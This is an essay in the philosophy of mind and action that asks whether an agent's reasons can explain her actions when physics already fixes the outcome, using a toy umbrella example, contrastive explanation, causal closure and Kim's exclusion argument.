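# Can an agent's reasons explain what it does if physics already fixes the outcome?

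## What is being asked when we ask whether reasons explain a physical path?

People explain their own and others' actions by giving reasons. A woman takes her umbrella because it is raining and she wants to stay dry. But her body is also a physical object, and someone who knew enough physics could in principle account for the same event without mentioning anything she believes or wants. Nerve signals reach her forearm, muscles contract, and her fingers close on the handle, while the particles that make up her body move as the laws of nature require. How the two accounts fit together is a standing problem in the philosophy of mind, action and science, because if the physical account is complete, the reasons may have nothing left to explain.

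In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how an immaterial soul could move a body. Most philosophers have since given up on souls, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) recounts how the worry moved to mental properties. Even if an event in the woman's brain moved her arm, we can still ask whether it made any difference to the movement that the event was a belief about rain.

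### The reason and the state of having it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations a person acts on, and separates both from the facts that explain the action. The differences are easiest to see when someone is mistaken. Suppose a woman mistakes a neighbour's sprinkler hitting her window for rain and takes an umbrella. Because it isn't raining, rain cannot justify taking the umbrella. Her motivating reason is the supposed rain, and the fact that she believes it is raining explains her action.

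From here on, a reason is something an agent takes to count in favour of an action or belief, and bases that action or belief on. A reason in this sense can be good or bad. Her fingers may close round the handle in just the same way whether the cause is the sprinkler or the storm.

It is still unclear where the reason is, since the rain is outside the woman's head. In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson described an agent's "primary reason" as a pair of mental states: a belief and a "pro-attitude", which is roughly a desire. Others, including Jonathan Dancy, reply that the woman's reason is what she believes (that it is raining), not her believing it, since she looks at the window rather than examining her own psychology. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* suggests that much of this quarrel comes from using one word both for the consideration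 she acts on and for the states of mind that explain her acting. The problem about physics concerns the states of mind, because she is in them and they have some basis in her brain. So "her reason explains the path" is short for "her having that reason explains it". The ordinary explanation also implies that she would have left the umbrella where it was if she had not believed it was raining or had not minded getting wet.

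### What the physical side consists of

A micro-state is the complete physical condition of a system at a moment, down to its smallest parts. The system here should include the woman's surroundings as well as her body, since a gust of wind could otherwise make any prediction wrong. A physical trajectory, or path, is the sequence of micro-states the system passes through over time.

Most parties to the debate accept that mental states supervene on physical ones, meaning there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. Thomas Kroedel, in *Mental Causation by Counterfactual Dependence* (2019), illustrates this with pictures made of dots on a three-by-three grid. Some of these pictures look the same after a half-turn. Two pictures with the same dots cannot differ in this symmetry, so the symmetry supervenes on the dots. But pictures with different dots can share it. If each of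 the nine places either has a dot or is blank, 32 of the 512 possible pictures have the symmetry, and each of those 32 arrangements is a realiser of it. Similarly, the realiser of a mental state on a given occasion is the particular physical state that amounts to having it then.

Multiple realisation is the thesis that one kind of mental state can have many different realisers. The textbook version compares creatures. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, for example, Alexander's pain goes with the firing of his "c-fibers" and Madeleine's with the firing of "q-fibers". Philosophers have long disputed whether real minds vary like that. The umbrella case needs only the weaker claim that the woman could have had the same belief with a few molecules in slightly different places, which is very hard to deny.

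Causal closure is the thesis that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, or at least physical causes that fix its chances. Its defenders argue for it mainly from the record of physics and physiology.

### A world with eight beginnings

There are far too many real micro-states to list, so a toy model helps. It has eight possible starting micro-states, numbered 1 to 8, and eight possible later ones, lettered *a* to *h*. A single deterministic law fixes which later micro-state follows each starting one.

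| What the woman has in mind | The law | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Believes it is raining and wants to stay dry | 1→*c*, 2→*a*, 3→*d*, 4→*b* | Takes the umbrella |
| Believes it is dry | 5→*g*, 6→*e*, 7→*h*, 8→*f* | Leaves the umbrella |

States 1 to 4 each realise the same belief and desire, and *a* to *d* each realise the same action. Her grip might be slightly tighter in *c* than in *a*, for example. Each path has only two micro-states, and the first determines the second.

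A deterministic law works like a mathematical function in that no input has two outputs, though several inputs may share one. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (Miao, 2023) builds this comparison into a theory of causation. In the toy example no two inputs share an output, so the law can also be read backwards. Anyone who finds the woman in *c* can work out that she began in 1.

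The table uses a law chosen so that every rain-believing state leads to an umbrella-taking one. A law that sent 2 to *e* and 6 to *a* would be just as deterministic, and real people sometimes forget their umbrellas. But this simple case is a fair place to begin because it gives reasons their best chance of explaining what the agent does.

### Why this rather than that?

Say the woman starts in state 1 and ends in *c*. Why did that happen? The question looks definite, and it isn't.

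In *Making a Difference* (1993), Peter Lipton considers a famine in India. A peasant blames the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government's failure to stock food. Both may be right about the causes, because the peasant is explaining why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, and the official is explaining why there is one in India rather than in other countries. An explanation of why this happened rather than that is a contrastive explanation, and the "that" is the foil. Lipton proposes that a contrastive explanation must cite a cause that made the difference between what happened and the foil. If the other countries also had a drought, the drought does not explain why the famine was in India rather than in those countries.

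He borrows a smaller case from the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. If Monash invited Lewis and Oxford did not, the invitation explains why he chose Monash. His wish to be among good friends also helped cause him to go, but it doesn't explain why he chose Monash *rather than Oxford*, because he had good friends in both places.

Most why-questions leave the foil unspoken, so hearers have to guess it. When asked why he robbed banks, Willie Sutton answered that banks were where the money was, which is a good answer if the question is why he robbed banks rather than candy stores. Besch and Gerstenberg, in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (2026), tested how people make the guess. Two hundred participants read short scenes, such as one in which Sally opens a window. Some picked the contrast they thought a questioner had in mind, while others judged what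 could have happened instead, what was most similar to the event, or what they would have expected beforehand. The chosen foils correlated most strongly with judgements of what could have happened instead (0.82, against 0.62 for similarity and 0.58 for prior expectation). All the foils offered were everyday ones, such as Frank opening the window, so the experiment cannot show that nobody ever wants to know about molecules. But it makes it likely that people who hear "Why did she take the umbrella?" will supply "rather than leave it".

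In the toy world, leaving the foil unstated makes the question vague. "Why *c* rather than not-*c*?" groups *a*, where she also takes the umbrella, with *g*, where she leaves it. Lipton points out that such open-ended questions are about what would have been different earlier if the later event had not occurred, and that this is often hopelessly vague. Here, had she not ended in *c*, she might have begun in 2, with the same belief, or in 5, with the opposite one. Naming the foil removes the vagueness, since *a* can only have come from 2 and *g* only from 5.

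That yields two requests for explanation, and a good deal depends on keeping them apart.

The *exact-path question* is "Why *c* rather than *a*?" The answer is that she began in state 1 rather than state 2. Her reason doesn't explain the difference, because she would have had it either way. Similarly, having friends at Monash doesn't explain why Lewis went there rather than to Oxford, because he had friends at Oxford too.

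The *kind-of-path question* is "Why does some umbrella-taking state occur rather than an umbrella-leaving one?" The reason at least looks like an answer to this question, because all four states in which she believes it is raining lead to taking the umbrella, and none of the four in which she believes it is dry does.

### Putting the two answers to a test

The philosopher Elliott Sober offers a more exact test for the comparison in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses*. X explains why E happened rather than A only if E happened and A did not, X truly describes what caused E and what caused A's absence, and X makes E more probable than A. A coin's fairness does not explain why it landed heads rather than tails, because fairness makes the two equally probable. Sober suggests that a natural measure of how well X explains the contrast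 is the probability X gives to E minus the probability it gives to A.

In the toy example, suppose that states 1 to 4 are equally likely given only that the woman believes it is raining and wants to stay dry. Each of *a* to *d* then has a probability of one quarter.

| Contrast | Score of the exact state (1) | Score of the reason |
|---|---|---|
| *c* rather than *a* | 1 − 0 = 1 | ¼ − ¼ = 0 |
| *c* rather than *g* | 1 − 0 = 1 | ¼ − 0 = ¼ |
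| Taking (*a* to *d*) rather than leaving (*e* to *h*) | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

The exact state meets the probability condition against all seven states she might have ended in instead of *c*, while the reason meets it only against the four in which she leaves the umbrella. This is an instance of Sober's main result, that a true deterministic theory explains every contrast among a given set of outcomes while a true probabilistic one often explains fewer. The zero in the top row depends on the assumption of equal likelihood. If state 1 were more common than state 2 among rain-believers, "she believes it is raining" would favour *c* slightly, but only because of which realisers are common. The bottom row doesn't need this assumption, because the reason scores 1 however likely each of the four realisers is.

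One might suspect that the kind-of-path question was chosen to favour the reason. Stephen Turner makes a similar complaint in his review of Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981). Garfinkel had argued that a micro-level account of a drunk driver's crash answers a different question from "he was drunk", because it contrasts the moment the accident began with the moment before. Turner wonders whether any explanation, however silly, could be matched with some contrast that suits it. The toy example partly answers him. The question of why she ended in one of *a*, *c*, *e* and *g* rather than one of *b*, *d*, *f* and *h* is just as coarse, yet the reason scores nothing on it. The reason does well on taking versus leaving, which is the contrast people ordinarily have in mind when they ask about an umbrella. Turner's complaint still has some force, because somebody has to choose the question.

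### What "redundant" would mean

The reason is redundant for the exact-path question, in the sense that it adds nothing to the answer and could not replace it. State 1 and the law determine *c*, and state 1 already fixes the belief because the mental supervenes on the physical. The belief without the state leaves four candidates possible. But this is only a mild criticism, since nobody who says "because it's raining" is trying to account for the position of every molecule in a hand.

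The charge that the reason is redundant is more serious for the kind-of-path question, because both the reason and the exact state can be used to answer it. State 1 leads to *c*, which is a case of taking the umbrella, and the charge is that this physical answer leaves the reason nothing to add. The bottom row of the table cannot settle the matter, because its scores reflect only Sober's condition about probability. Sober also requires that X describe what *caused* the outcome, and according to the exclusion argument, the belief has no causal role because its realiser is already sufficient.

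There is still a case for citing the reason. Sober imagines a thousand draws from an urn of coloured balls. A deterministic explanation of the results might have to consist of a thousand separate physical stories, while the make-up of the urn gives one short account of them all. He counts both detail and unification as explanatory virtues, and does not conclude that the long story is a bad explanation. A winter of wet mornings would be similar, since the micro-state would differ each time but the reason would be the same. Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, and "she believed it was raining" does so because it rules out states 5 to 8.

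But a good summary would do that too. Suppose someone who had never heard of minds sorted the starting states into "low" (1 to 4) and "high" (5 to 8). "Because she was in a low state" would get the same score as "because she believed it was raining" in every row. Anyone who thinks the belief really explains why she took the umbrella has to find something in it that "low" leaves out.

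## Is the physical world closed to outside causes?

The simplest thing a belief could add to "low" is an extra cause. Suppose the woman's belief that it was raining moved something in her brain that physical causes alone would have left in place. An account of the particles would then be missing one of the causes, and her reason would not be redundant. The principle of causal closure rules out such extra causes. Much of the case against reasons rests on this principle, but as Vicente (2006) points out in *On the Causal Completeness of Physics*, no physics textbook lists it among the laws. Philosophers have had to work out what exactly it claims and why anyone should believe it.

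### How much closure rules out

*The Causal Closure Principle* (Gibb 2015) collects nine formulations of the principle from the literature. They differ a good deal in strength, and three of them show the range.

| Version of closure | What it leaves open for a non-physical belief |
|---|---|
| Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause | It could be a link in the chain from brain to hand, or a second sufficient cause alongside the physical one |
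| Every physical event that has a cause has physical causes that fix its chances | The same, and the outcome may be partly a matter of luck |
| No physical event has a non-physical cause | Nothing: the belief can move her hand only if it is itself physical |

The principle that physical events never have non-physical causes would be the most useful to a physicalist, but it is also the hardest to defend. Dualists, who hold that mental events are not physical, deny it, so assuming it at the outset begs the question against them, as Lowe (2000) argues in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*.

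Asking only for a sufficient physical cause has the opposite fault of being too weak to rule out non-physical causes. Imagine a brain event 100 milliseconds before the woman's hand moves. Ten milliseconds later it produces a non-physical mental event, which helps to move the hand. The brain event is still a sufficient cause, since it guarantees the movement, but it works through the mind. One remedy, close to a principle of the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, is to require a sufficient physical cause at every time at which the movement has any cause at all. Lowe replies that this goes far beyond the evidence, because there would have to be such a cause at 90 milliseconds, at 89.9, and so on without end. He is right that no physiologist has checked. But in the equations of physics, the complete state at any moment determines the state at any later one. If those equations hold in her brain, which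 is the point in dispute, the physical state at 90 milliseconds is a sufficient cause.

The version about chances shows that closure doesn't require determinism. Suppose state 1 had a 90% chance of leading to a state in which the woman takes her umbrella and a 10% chance of leading to one in which she leaves it. Her world would still be closed as long as physical causes alone set those odds, but it would be open if a non-physical wish could raise the 90% to 95% with every particle in the same place. Philosophers wrote this version with quantum mechanics in mind, because on many interpretations it gives only probabilities.

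Closure is a claim only about physical events that have causes, so it doesn't imply that physics explains every fact. An uncaused Big Bang would not violate it, and neither would an angel who watched the woman choose her umbrella without intervening. Kleiner and Hartmann (2021), in *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice*, give a similarly modest definition for theories of consciousness, on which a theory respects closure if it posits no changes to the physical events that natural science already accounts for. This allows a theorist to say a great deal about minds, and it leaves open whether "because she believed it was raining" is a good explanation of anything.

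### Conservation of energy and the missing forces

The oldest argument for closure appeals to conservation laws. Tiehen (2022), in *Causation in Physics and in Physicalism*, traces it to Leibniz, who objected that Descartes's souls would violate these laws. Hermann von Helmholtz, who gave the conservation of energy its general mathematical form in 1847, used it to argue against biologists who believed in a special life force. If such a force could switch off a body's gravity, one could lift the body without doing work and then get work from its fall, which would create energy. As a student, Helmholtz had signed an oath that only ordinary physical and chemical forces act in living things.

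David Papineau's "The Rise of Physicalism" (2001) contains one of the most thorough modern arguments for closure, which Gibb examines in *Physical Determinability*. Closure doesn't follow from conservation of energy alone, though Papineau first thought it did. Conservation only requires the total energy to stay the same, and it would if there were a special mental energy and the brain gained exactly what the mind lost. So he argues separately that there is no such energy. Forces that once looked special have turned out to be combinations of a few basic ones, all of which conserve energy. And if mental forces acted on nerves and muscles, physiologists should have noticed, but they have found no such forces in more than a century of detailed work.

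Gibb doesn't dispute those findings, but she argues that closure follows from them only with two further assumptions, which Papineau never states. The first is that a mind could not redistribute the energy in a brain without adding some. But C. D. Broad suggested in the 1920s that mental events cause energy to move between physical events without adding any. The second assumption is that something non-physical could help to determine a physical effect only by changing the amount of energy or moving it around. Gibb thinks it could also do so by stopping something else from interfering.

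In the stock example of what philosophers call double prevention, an enemy pilot is about to shoot down a bomber on its way to a target, and an escorting fighter shoots the enemy down first. The target would have survived without the fighter, but the fighter never touched it or passed any energy to it.

Tiehen uses an example to show that no set of physical truths, however complete, entails that the physical world is causally closed. A cue ball strikes an eight ball, which rolls into a pocket. A non-physical substance, "ectoplasm", is about to stop the eight ball, but a second one, "prevectoplasm", prevents it from doing so. Every physical fact is as it would have been without the two substances. The ball speeds up and slows down as usual, and energy is conserved. But without the prevectoplasm, the ectoplasm would have stopped the ball before it reached the pocket, so a physical event has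 a non-physical cause.

This works logically if preventing a preventer counts as causing. But for it to describe the woman and her umbrella, some non-physical influence would have to be ready to stop her hand, and her wish to stay dry would have to block that influence every time without leaving a trace. That is a lot to assume, and Tiehen doesn't claim that it happens. He also concedes that the physical truths entail closure if one adds that the world contains nothing else, but adding that assumes physicalism.

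So the case for closure has to be inductive, and induction supports it fairly well. Since Leibniz, scientists have kept finding physical causes for physical effects, including the ones in living bodies that once looked hardest to explain. Vicente notes that belief in closure has come and gone. The Epicureans and Leibniz held it, and its later appearances coincide with belief in universally conserved quantities, which might suggest that people inferred it from the conservation laws without independent evidence. But the physical causes found since Leibniz would still be some evidence for closure even if the conservation laws needed revision.

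### What anyone has tested inside a brain

In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* (2021), the physicist Sean Carroll argues from particle physics rather than physiology. He concludes that what we know of physics should make us sceptical of proposals to modify its laws to account for the mind. Under everyday conditions, the standard model of particle physics and general relativity, which Carroll follows Frank Wilczek in calling the Core Theory, cover the electrons and nuclei in a human body and the forces between them. Experiments should by now have detected any further field strong enough to push those particles around in a brain.

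Carroll has also written that non-physical mental causation would "overthrow everything we think we have learned about modern physics". *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019) argues that this is overstated, since it is hard to see why such causation would overthrow, for example, the theorem that connects a particle's spin with its statistical behaviour. But the paper largely agrees with Carroll about psychic powers, because experimenters ought to have found any particles or fields that carried them.

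Don Page, another physicist, drew a different lesson from reading Carroll. Hardly anyone performs fundamental physics experiments inside conscious beings, because dead matter is easier to work with. Page (2020), in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings*, says that we therefore have "virtually no direct evidence" about whether the Core Theory fully describes them. He considers whether signals might cross the conscious part of a brain faster than light. If that part is about three nanometres across, a signal would arrive some 10 attoseconds (billionths of a billionth of a second) earlier than light would. If it is 10 centimetres across, the signal would arrive about 300 picoseconds (millionths of a millionth of a second) earlier. Page thinks such an effect improbable, but nobody has searched for it with anything like the sensitivity probably needed to detect it.

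Adrian Kent, who works on the foundations of quantum theory, takes the possibility more seriously. In *Quanta and Qualia* (2016), he gave reasons for suspecting that conscious observers depart very slightly from quantum dynamics, and called for more experiments involving them. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), he gives a credence of 0.2 that there are new laws of physical change connected with consciousness. He grants that current physics describes living creatures very well, and that any new effects would have to be very subtle.

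No measurement supports the 0.2. Kent relies mainly on William James's argument that if consciousness had no effects, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that what we enjoy tends to be good for us and what hurts tends to be bad. This is a reason to doubt epiphenomenalism, the view that mental properties have no effects. It is a reason to doubt closure only for someone who thinks closure leads to epiphenomenalism, which is the point in dispute.

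Page's observation is fair, though. The evidence about brains is indirect. Physicists have tested electrons very thoroughly outside brains, and nobody has found any difference between those electrons and the ones inside.

Physical laws have held up well outside brains, so large departures from them inside brains are very unlikely, though tiny ones can't be ruled out. The claim that the physical world is closed to outside causes is well supported but unproven, and most parties to the debate about reasons accept it.

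### Jupiter, cigarettes and chess on two planets

Another objection accepts all the laws of physics but denies that they determine what a brain does. The cosmologist George Ellis and the theoretical physicist Carlo Rovelli argued about this by email, and Ellis's *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain* (2020) includes an edited version of the exchange.

Rovelli claims that the physical world is closed in the sense that the initial microphysical data fix the probabilities of everything that happens later. His example is a drop of water on the beach at Marseille. Nobody could calculate its motion from the pull of every grain of matter in the solar system, but the calculation is easy with a few planets in place of the grains. It shows that the drop came slightly higher last Tuesday because of Jupiter, even though Jupiter is nothing more than its grains. Rovelli thinks his excitement moves the electrons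 in his body in the same sense.

Ellis asks whether Rovelli therefore accepts that high-level causes are real. Rovelli does, in a sense, and gives smoking as an example. "Smoking" stands for a huge collection of micro-states, many of which evolve by ordinary physical law into micro-states that we call a person with cancer, while nearly identical micro-states without the smoking do not. Rovelli accepts that smoking causes cancer if this is what the claim means. The woman's belief works the same way in the toy world, where it stands for states 1 to 4.

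Ellis suggests that the high-level situation sets the context in which the microphysics acts. Rovelli objects that a change of context is always a change in the micro-state too. His example is chess on two planets that look just alike, except that on one of them a player may castle after moving the king. The games will go differently, but the players must remember different rules, so their synapses differ, and therefore so do the micro-states.

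Ellis then asks whether the micro-state covers only one person's brain or something larger. Rovelli says it covers something larger, because many outside influences affect what a person does.

In his full response, Ellis agrees with Rovelli about short periods, when a brain's wiring stays the same. He thinks Rovelli's claim fails over longer periods, because the brain constantly receives new data and learning alters its connections, which changes where electrons and ions can later flow. A brain's micro-state in 2018, for example, did not contain the news that a pandemic had begun. Ellis also insists on explaining particular events, such as the words in Rovelli's emails, and not just their statistics.

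Ellis is right that if the woman hears a weather forecast, no earlier state of her brain alone determines that she will take the umbrella. But Rovelli had already enlarged the system to include the radio, the forecaster and the clouds, and learning is one of the physical changes within it. Ellis calls enlarging the system this way the "whole universe gambit" and has several replies.

One is that quantum events are random. This counts against determinism, but closure in terms of chances allows for it. To get more from it, Ellis would need the woman's reasons to select among the outcomes that physics leaves open. Here supervenience gets in the way. The complete micro-state already settles what she believes and wants, so

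P(takes umbrella | micro-state and reason) = P(takes umbrella | micro-state).

If an agent's reasons made an action more or less likely than the physical micro-state implies, the physical probabilities would be wrong, and Ellis says firmly that microphysics is not wrong.

He also appeals to multiple realisation, arguing that the same incoming information can leave a brain in any of billions of micro-states, so the information can't determine which one. That is true of information described as "she heard that it would rain". But Rovelli starts from the exact state of the sound waves and of the brain they reach, and multiple realisation doesn't show that more than one outcome can follow from that state.

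In some chaotic models of the weather, the error in a forecast grows so fast that shrinking the initial error cannot extend the forecast beyond a certain time. Ellis gives decisions about umbrellas as an example of what such weather affects. But Edward Lorenz, who described these systems in 1969, called them "formally deterministic". Two nearly identical skies may develop very differently, but each has only one possible future. Ellis answers that no physical state is infinitely precise. If so, determinism fails again, and physics fixes only the chances of different outcomes. The same is true of the random mutations of viruses, which he also cites.

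His last reply is that people respond to social facts, such as a lockdown, by interpreting them. Even here, he concedes that Rovelli's view of the enlarged system could hold if the events that set off such policies were not random. His reply therefore depends on those events being random, which is compatible with closure.

Part of the disagreement is over what "causal closure" means. Ellis (2020), in *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts*, uses the term for a full set of conditions that determines a real outcome, and argues that such a set always spans several levels, from particles to societies. He is right that equations alone do not determine how a person's hand moves. Determining that also requires the initial data and the constraints, such as the layout of a crystal or of a nervous system. Rovelli holds that these constraints are themselves arrangements of particles,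 so they are already part of the micro-state.

### Are there causes in fundamental physics?

Rovelli says in passing that he agrees with Bertrand Russell that physics contains laws but no causes. Russell argued in 1912 that the law of causality was "a relic of a bygone age", which survived only because people wrongly supposed it to do no harm. If Russell was right, it is unclear what "sufficient physical cause" means.

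One argument is that causes normally come before their effects, but the basic equations of physics work equally well forward and backward in time. In the toy law, for example, state 1 and *c* each fix the other. Nobody would conclude from this that the woman's taking the umbrella caused her to believe it was raining.

The other concerns size. We usually name small, local causes, such as a match that starts a fire. But a physical state that guarantees what happens at the woman's hand one second later has to include everything that could reach her hand in that second, because anything left out could change the outcome. Nothing travels faster than light, so the state has to include everything within about 300,000 kilometres, which is more than three-quarters of the way to the Moon. A few neurons are a minute part of what physicists call an event's past light cone, the set of all earlier events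 from which light or anything slower could reach it.

Linford (2025), in *Without microphysical causation, just anything cannot begin to exist just anywhere*, illustrates the consequence with an agent who has three neural circuits. The first realises an intention to act and leads to the action. The second realises the same intention, but a mad scientist has disconnected it from the action. The third realises an intention not to act. Surely only the first explains what the agent does. Yet all three lie in the action's past light cone, and none has priority under the microphysical laws. According to Linford, we can single out the first circuit only after coarse-graining, which means grouping many micro-states into a few classes.

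The distinction between exact paths and kinds of path helps to explain why. Altering the disconnected circuit changes its minute gravitational pull on the hand, so the hand ends up in a slightly different micro-state. Nearly everything nearby therefore matters to the exact path. But whether the agent acts at all depends a great deal on the connected circuit and very little on the disconnected one. Everyday causes seem to belong to coarser questions like this one.

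Few philosophers now follow Russell in giving up causes altogether. Those he influenced, the neo-Russellians, usually hold that causes are real but not fundamental. We need them to tell which medical treatments work, for example. Tiehen points out that this view weakens the inductive case for closure. If there are no causes in fundamental physics, it provides no instances of physical causes producing physical effects, and the evidence for the induction has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from thermodynamics or chemistry.

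### Production and dependence

Kim had a stronger idea of causation, in which a cause *produces* its effect. Production is often explained as a physical process that carries energy or some other conserved quantity, as when a cue ball transfers its motion to another ball. The rival conception is dependence, which means that the effect would not have happened, or would have been less likely, without the cause. In the example of the escorting fighter, the target's destruction depends on the fighter, but the fighter doesn't produce it. According to Tiehen, Kim acknowledged in 2007 that his exclusion argument relies on production.

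Production would restore local causes to the physical world, but it doesn't fully answer Russell. If the collision is run backwards, the equations describe the second ball giving its motion to the first, so the direction from cause to effect has to come from something other than the equations.

Requiring a cause to produce its effect may also rule out too much of what happens in the body. When a nerve signal reaches a muscle fibre, calcium floods the fibre and moves a protein that had been blocking the sites where the fibre's filaments grip one another. The filaments then pull, using fuel already in the muscle. This is double prevention, because the signal removes what was preventing the contraction and doesn't strictly produce it. Anyone who denies on these grounds that the woman's belief moved her hand will also have to deny that her motor neurons did.

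Barry Loewer's 2007 reply to Kim argues that dependence is as much mental causation as a physicalist can hope for, and that physicalists should be content with it. That seems reasonable, since if causation required production, neurons would not count as causes either. Loewer's side must still show that an agent's action depends on her belief and not just on the belief's realiser.

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Causal Stance*, argue that causal closure can't be stated in the language of physics. Newton's law *f = ma* relates force, mass and acceleration without marking any of them as the cause. An engineer who wants to change an acceleration by changing the force reads the law in one direction, which Ohmura and Kuniyoshi write as *a := f/m*. Similarly, warming a room changes the reading on a thermometer, but changing the reading doesn't warm the room. Causal closure requires this asymmetry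 between cause and effect, while physical determinism requires only the equations, and they accuse Kim of conflating closure with determinism.

They also describe a model with two layers, in which the upper layer sets goals and a feedback mechanism adjusts the lower layer to meet them. They call the lower layer physical and the upper one mental, and conclude that the physical world is not closed to outside causes, even though the system as a whole is deterministic. This second step is less impressive than the first. The upper layer also consists of physical parts, as they acknowledge, so closure fails only because they call just the lower layer "physical". A defender of closure would count both layers as physical and have no objection to the model.

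### Determination without causes

Suppose fundamental physics determines what happens, or its chances, without causing it. The answer to the exact-path question is still "She began in state 1," whether or not anyone calls state 1 a cause.

The kind-of-path objection was that the woman's belief has no causal role because its physical realiser has already filled it. That objection fails if micro-states are not causes, because then they have not filled any causal role. Linford mentions that Papineau and Mark Pexton have both proposed dealing with the exclusion problem along these lines.

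But the problem can return at a level above physics, in neuroscience. The causes neuroscientists name, such as a burst of firing in the motor cortex, are also coarse-grained. If that burst made her fingers close on the handle, the belief's rival is a small patch of tissue in her head, rather than a ball of matter reaching most of the way to the Moon. We can then ask what her belief contributed, and Russell's argument doesn't help us answer that.

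## How does the exclusion argument make reasons redundant?

The best-known argument that her belief contributed nothing is Jaegwon Kim's, developed from the late 1980s onwards. He did not welcome the conclusion. In *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, Kim (2005) warns that without mental causation we would lose both agency and knowledge, because agency requires intentions to move our limbs, and knowledge depends on perceiving, remembering and reasoning, which are causal processes. His target is nonreductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend wholly on physical ones, are not identical with them, and still have effects. Kim thinks nobody can consistently hold all three claims.

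### From a belief to an intention

Suppose the woman's belief that it is raining leads her to intend to take her umbrella. A pattern of activity in her brain, P, realises the belief, and a moment later another pattern, Q, realises the intention.

The argument starts with the question of why she has the intention. One answer is that her belief caused it. Another is that Q is present, which is enough for the intention whatever happened beforehand. Kim sees a tension between these answers and resolves it by saying that the belief causes the intention *by* causing Q. The dot pictures make this plausible, since the only way to make one symmetrical is to arrange its dots. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, replies that a nonreductive physicalist should see no tension, because an intention can have both an earlier cause and a present physical basis. But he doesn't dispute that the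 belief has to cause Q.

In the second stage, Q has two candidate causes, the belief and P. Since P is sufficient for the belief, P seems to qualify as a cause of anything the belief causes. Causal closure also requires Q to have some physical cause at the time of the belief. Kim then applies the exclusion principle: if an event has a sufficient cause at some time, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it at that time, unless the event is overdetermined. He thinks genuine overdetermination involves separate causal chains, as when two gunmen fire at once, and the belief and P are not separate in that way. So P causes Q and the belief does not, and by the first stage the belief does not cause the intention either. The second stage alone is enough to show that the belief doesn't move her hand, because the movement is already a physical event.

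The exclusion principle doesn't mention minds, so it doesn't by itself establish whether the belief or P is the cause. Kim uses closure to select P. But as Marras and Yli-Vakkuri point out in *The “Supervenience Argument”*, one version of his argument doesn't need closure, because supervenience already makes P a cause. Gaps in closure therefore wouldn't protect the woman's reason from this version.

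Marras and Yli-Vakkuri also object to the way Kim counts events. A nonreductive physicalist says that believing it is raining and having P are different properties, but one event in her brain might have both, leaving no second cause to exclude. Kim therefore needs an unstated assumption about when events are identical, which they think begs the question. That is a fair objection to Kim's wording, but it doesn't remove the worry. Block's example is a singer who breaks a glass by shrieking "Peace and quiet". The shriek has a pitch and a meaning, but only the pitch matters to whether the glass breaks. Even if the belief and P are one event, we can ask whether its being a belief about rain matters any more to how her hand moves than the shriek's meaning does to the glass breaking.

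In the toy world, Kim's first stage implies that the belief makes her take the umbrella by making *c* happen. This moves the discussion from the kind of path, which the reason seemed to explain well, towards the exact path, which it never explained.

### Excluding causes and excluding explanations

Kim's earliest version of the argument, in *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion* (1989), was about explanations. Kim asked whether climbing a ladder can have both a physiological explanation and one in terms of the climber's goals and beliefs. Norman Malcolm had answered in 1968 that it cannot. Kim's principle of explanatory exclusion says only that no event has more than one *complete and independent* explanation, so the two accounts can both be right if one is incomplete or depends on the other.

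As Kim first stated it, this principle is fairly harmless to explanations like "because she believed it was raining", although it looks like the more direct threat to them. A nonreductive physicalist already accepts that the woman's mental states depend on her physical ones, so the explanation by reasons is not independent of the physical explanation, and the principle doesn't exclude it.

Causal exclusion is the greater threat because it rules out mental causes even when they depend on physical ones. Kim once thought that a pain could count as a cause by supervening on a brain state that was a cause. By 2005 he considered this "an empty verbal ploy", as Moore (2016) recounts in *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation*. Moore argues that the principle about explanations should change to match, so that a complete physical explanation excludes even the explanations that depend on it.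 He argues, for example, that if a physical account of how the brain remodels its connections completely explains why someone fell asleep, we can drop the explanation that she was tired.

It would be odd to stop citing tiredness on those grounds, which makes the stronger principle harder to believe. Moore appeals to parsimony, the rule that we should not posit more than we need. But a physicalist who mentions tiredness posits nothing extra, because the person's physical state already guarantees that they are tired.

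Explanatory exclusion follows from causal exclusion only with a further premise. Kim calls this premise explanatory realism, the view that one thing explains another in virtue of some objective relation between them, usually causation. If the belief is not a cause, then no causal relation makes "because she believed it was raining" a correct explanation. In *Causas excludentes*, Fuhrmann and Mendonça defend an inference of this kind, but they also separate causal relevance from explanatory relevance. On their view, a mental property can help to explain a physical effect without causing it, if it is grounded in the right way in properties that do cause the effect.

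So a person could accept causal exclusion and still explain actions by reasons. Lewis's account of explanation would allow it too. But if causal exclusion is true, a reason is only a useful label, like "low", for a group of brain states, and most people who say that someone acted *because* of a belief mean more than that.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

Kim's argument can also be stated as a puzzle, which leaves open where the mistake lies. In *Exclusion Excluded*, Weslake (2024) gives four claims that cannot all be true.

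| Claim | The view that results from dropping it |
|---|---|
| Non-Reductionism: mental properties are distinct from physical properties, which necessitate them | Reductive physicalism: mental properties are physical properties |
| Completeness: every event has a complete causal explanation in physical terms | Interactionism: minds add causes of their own |
| Mental Causation: some causal explanations of events cite mental properties | Epiphenomenalism: mental properties have no effects |
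| Exclusion: a complete causal explanation in terms of one set of properties rules out any in terms of others | Compatibilism: the mental and physical explanations are both correct |

Non-Reductionism is the claim that mental properties are distinct from physical properties and that physical properties necessitate them. Only denying the distinctness helps, because someone who denies just the necessitation is a property dualist and still has to choose which of the other three claims to reject.

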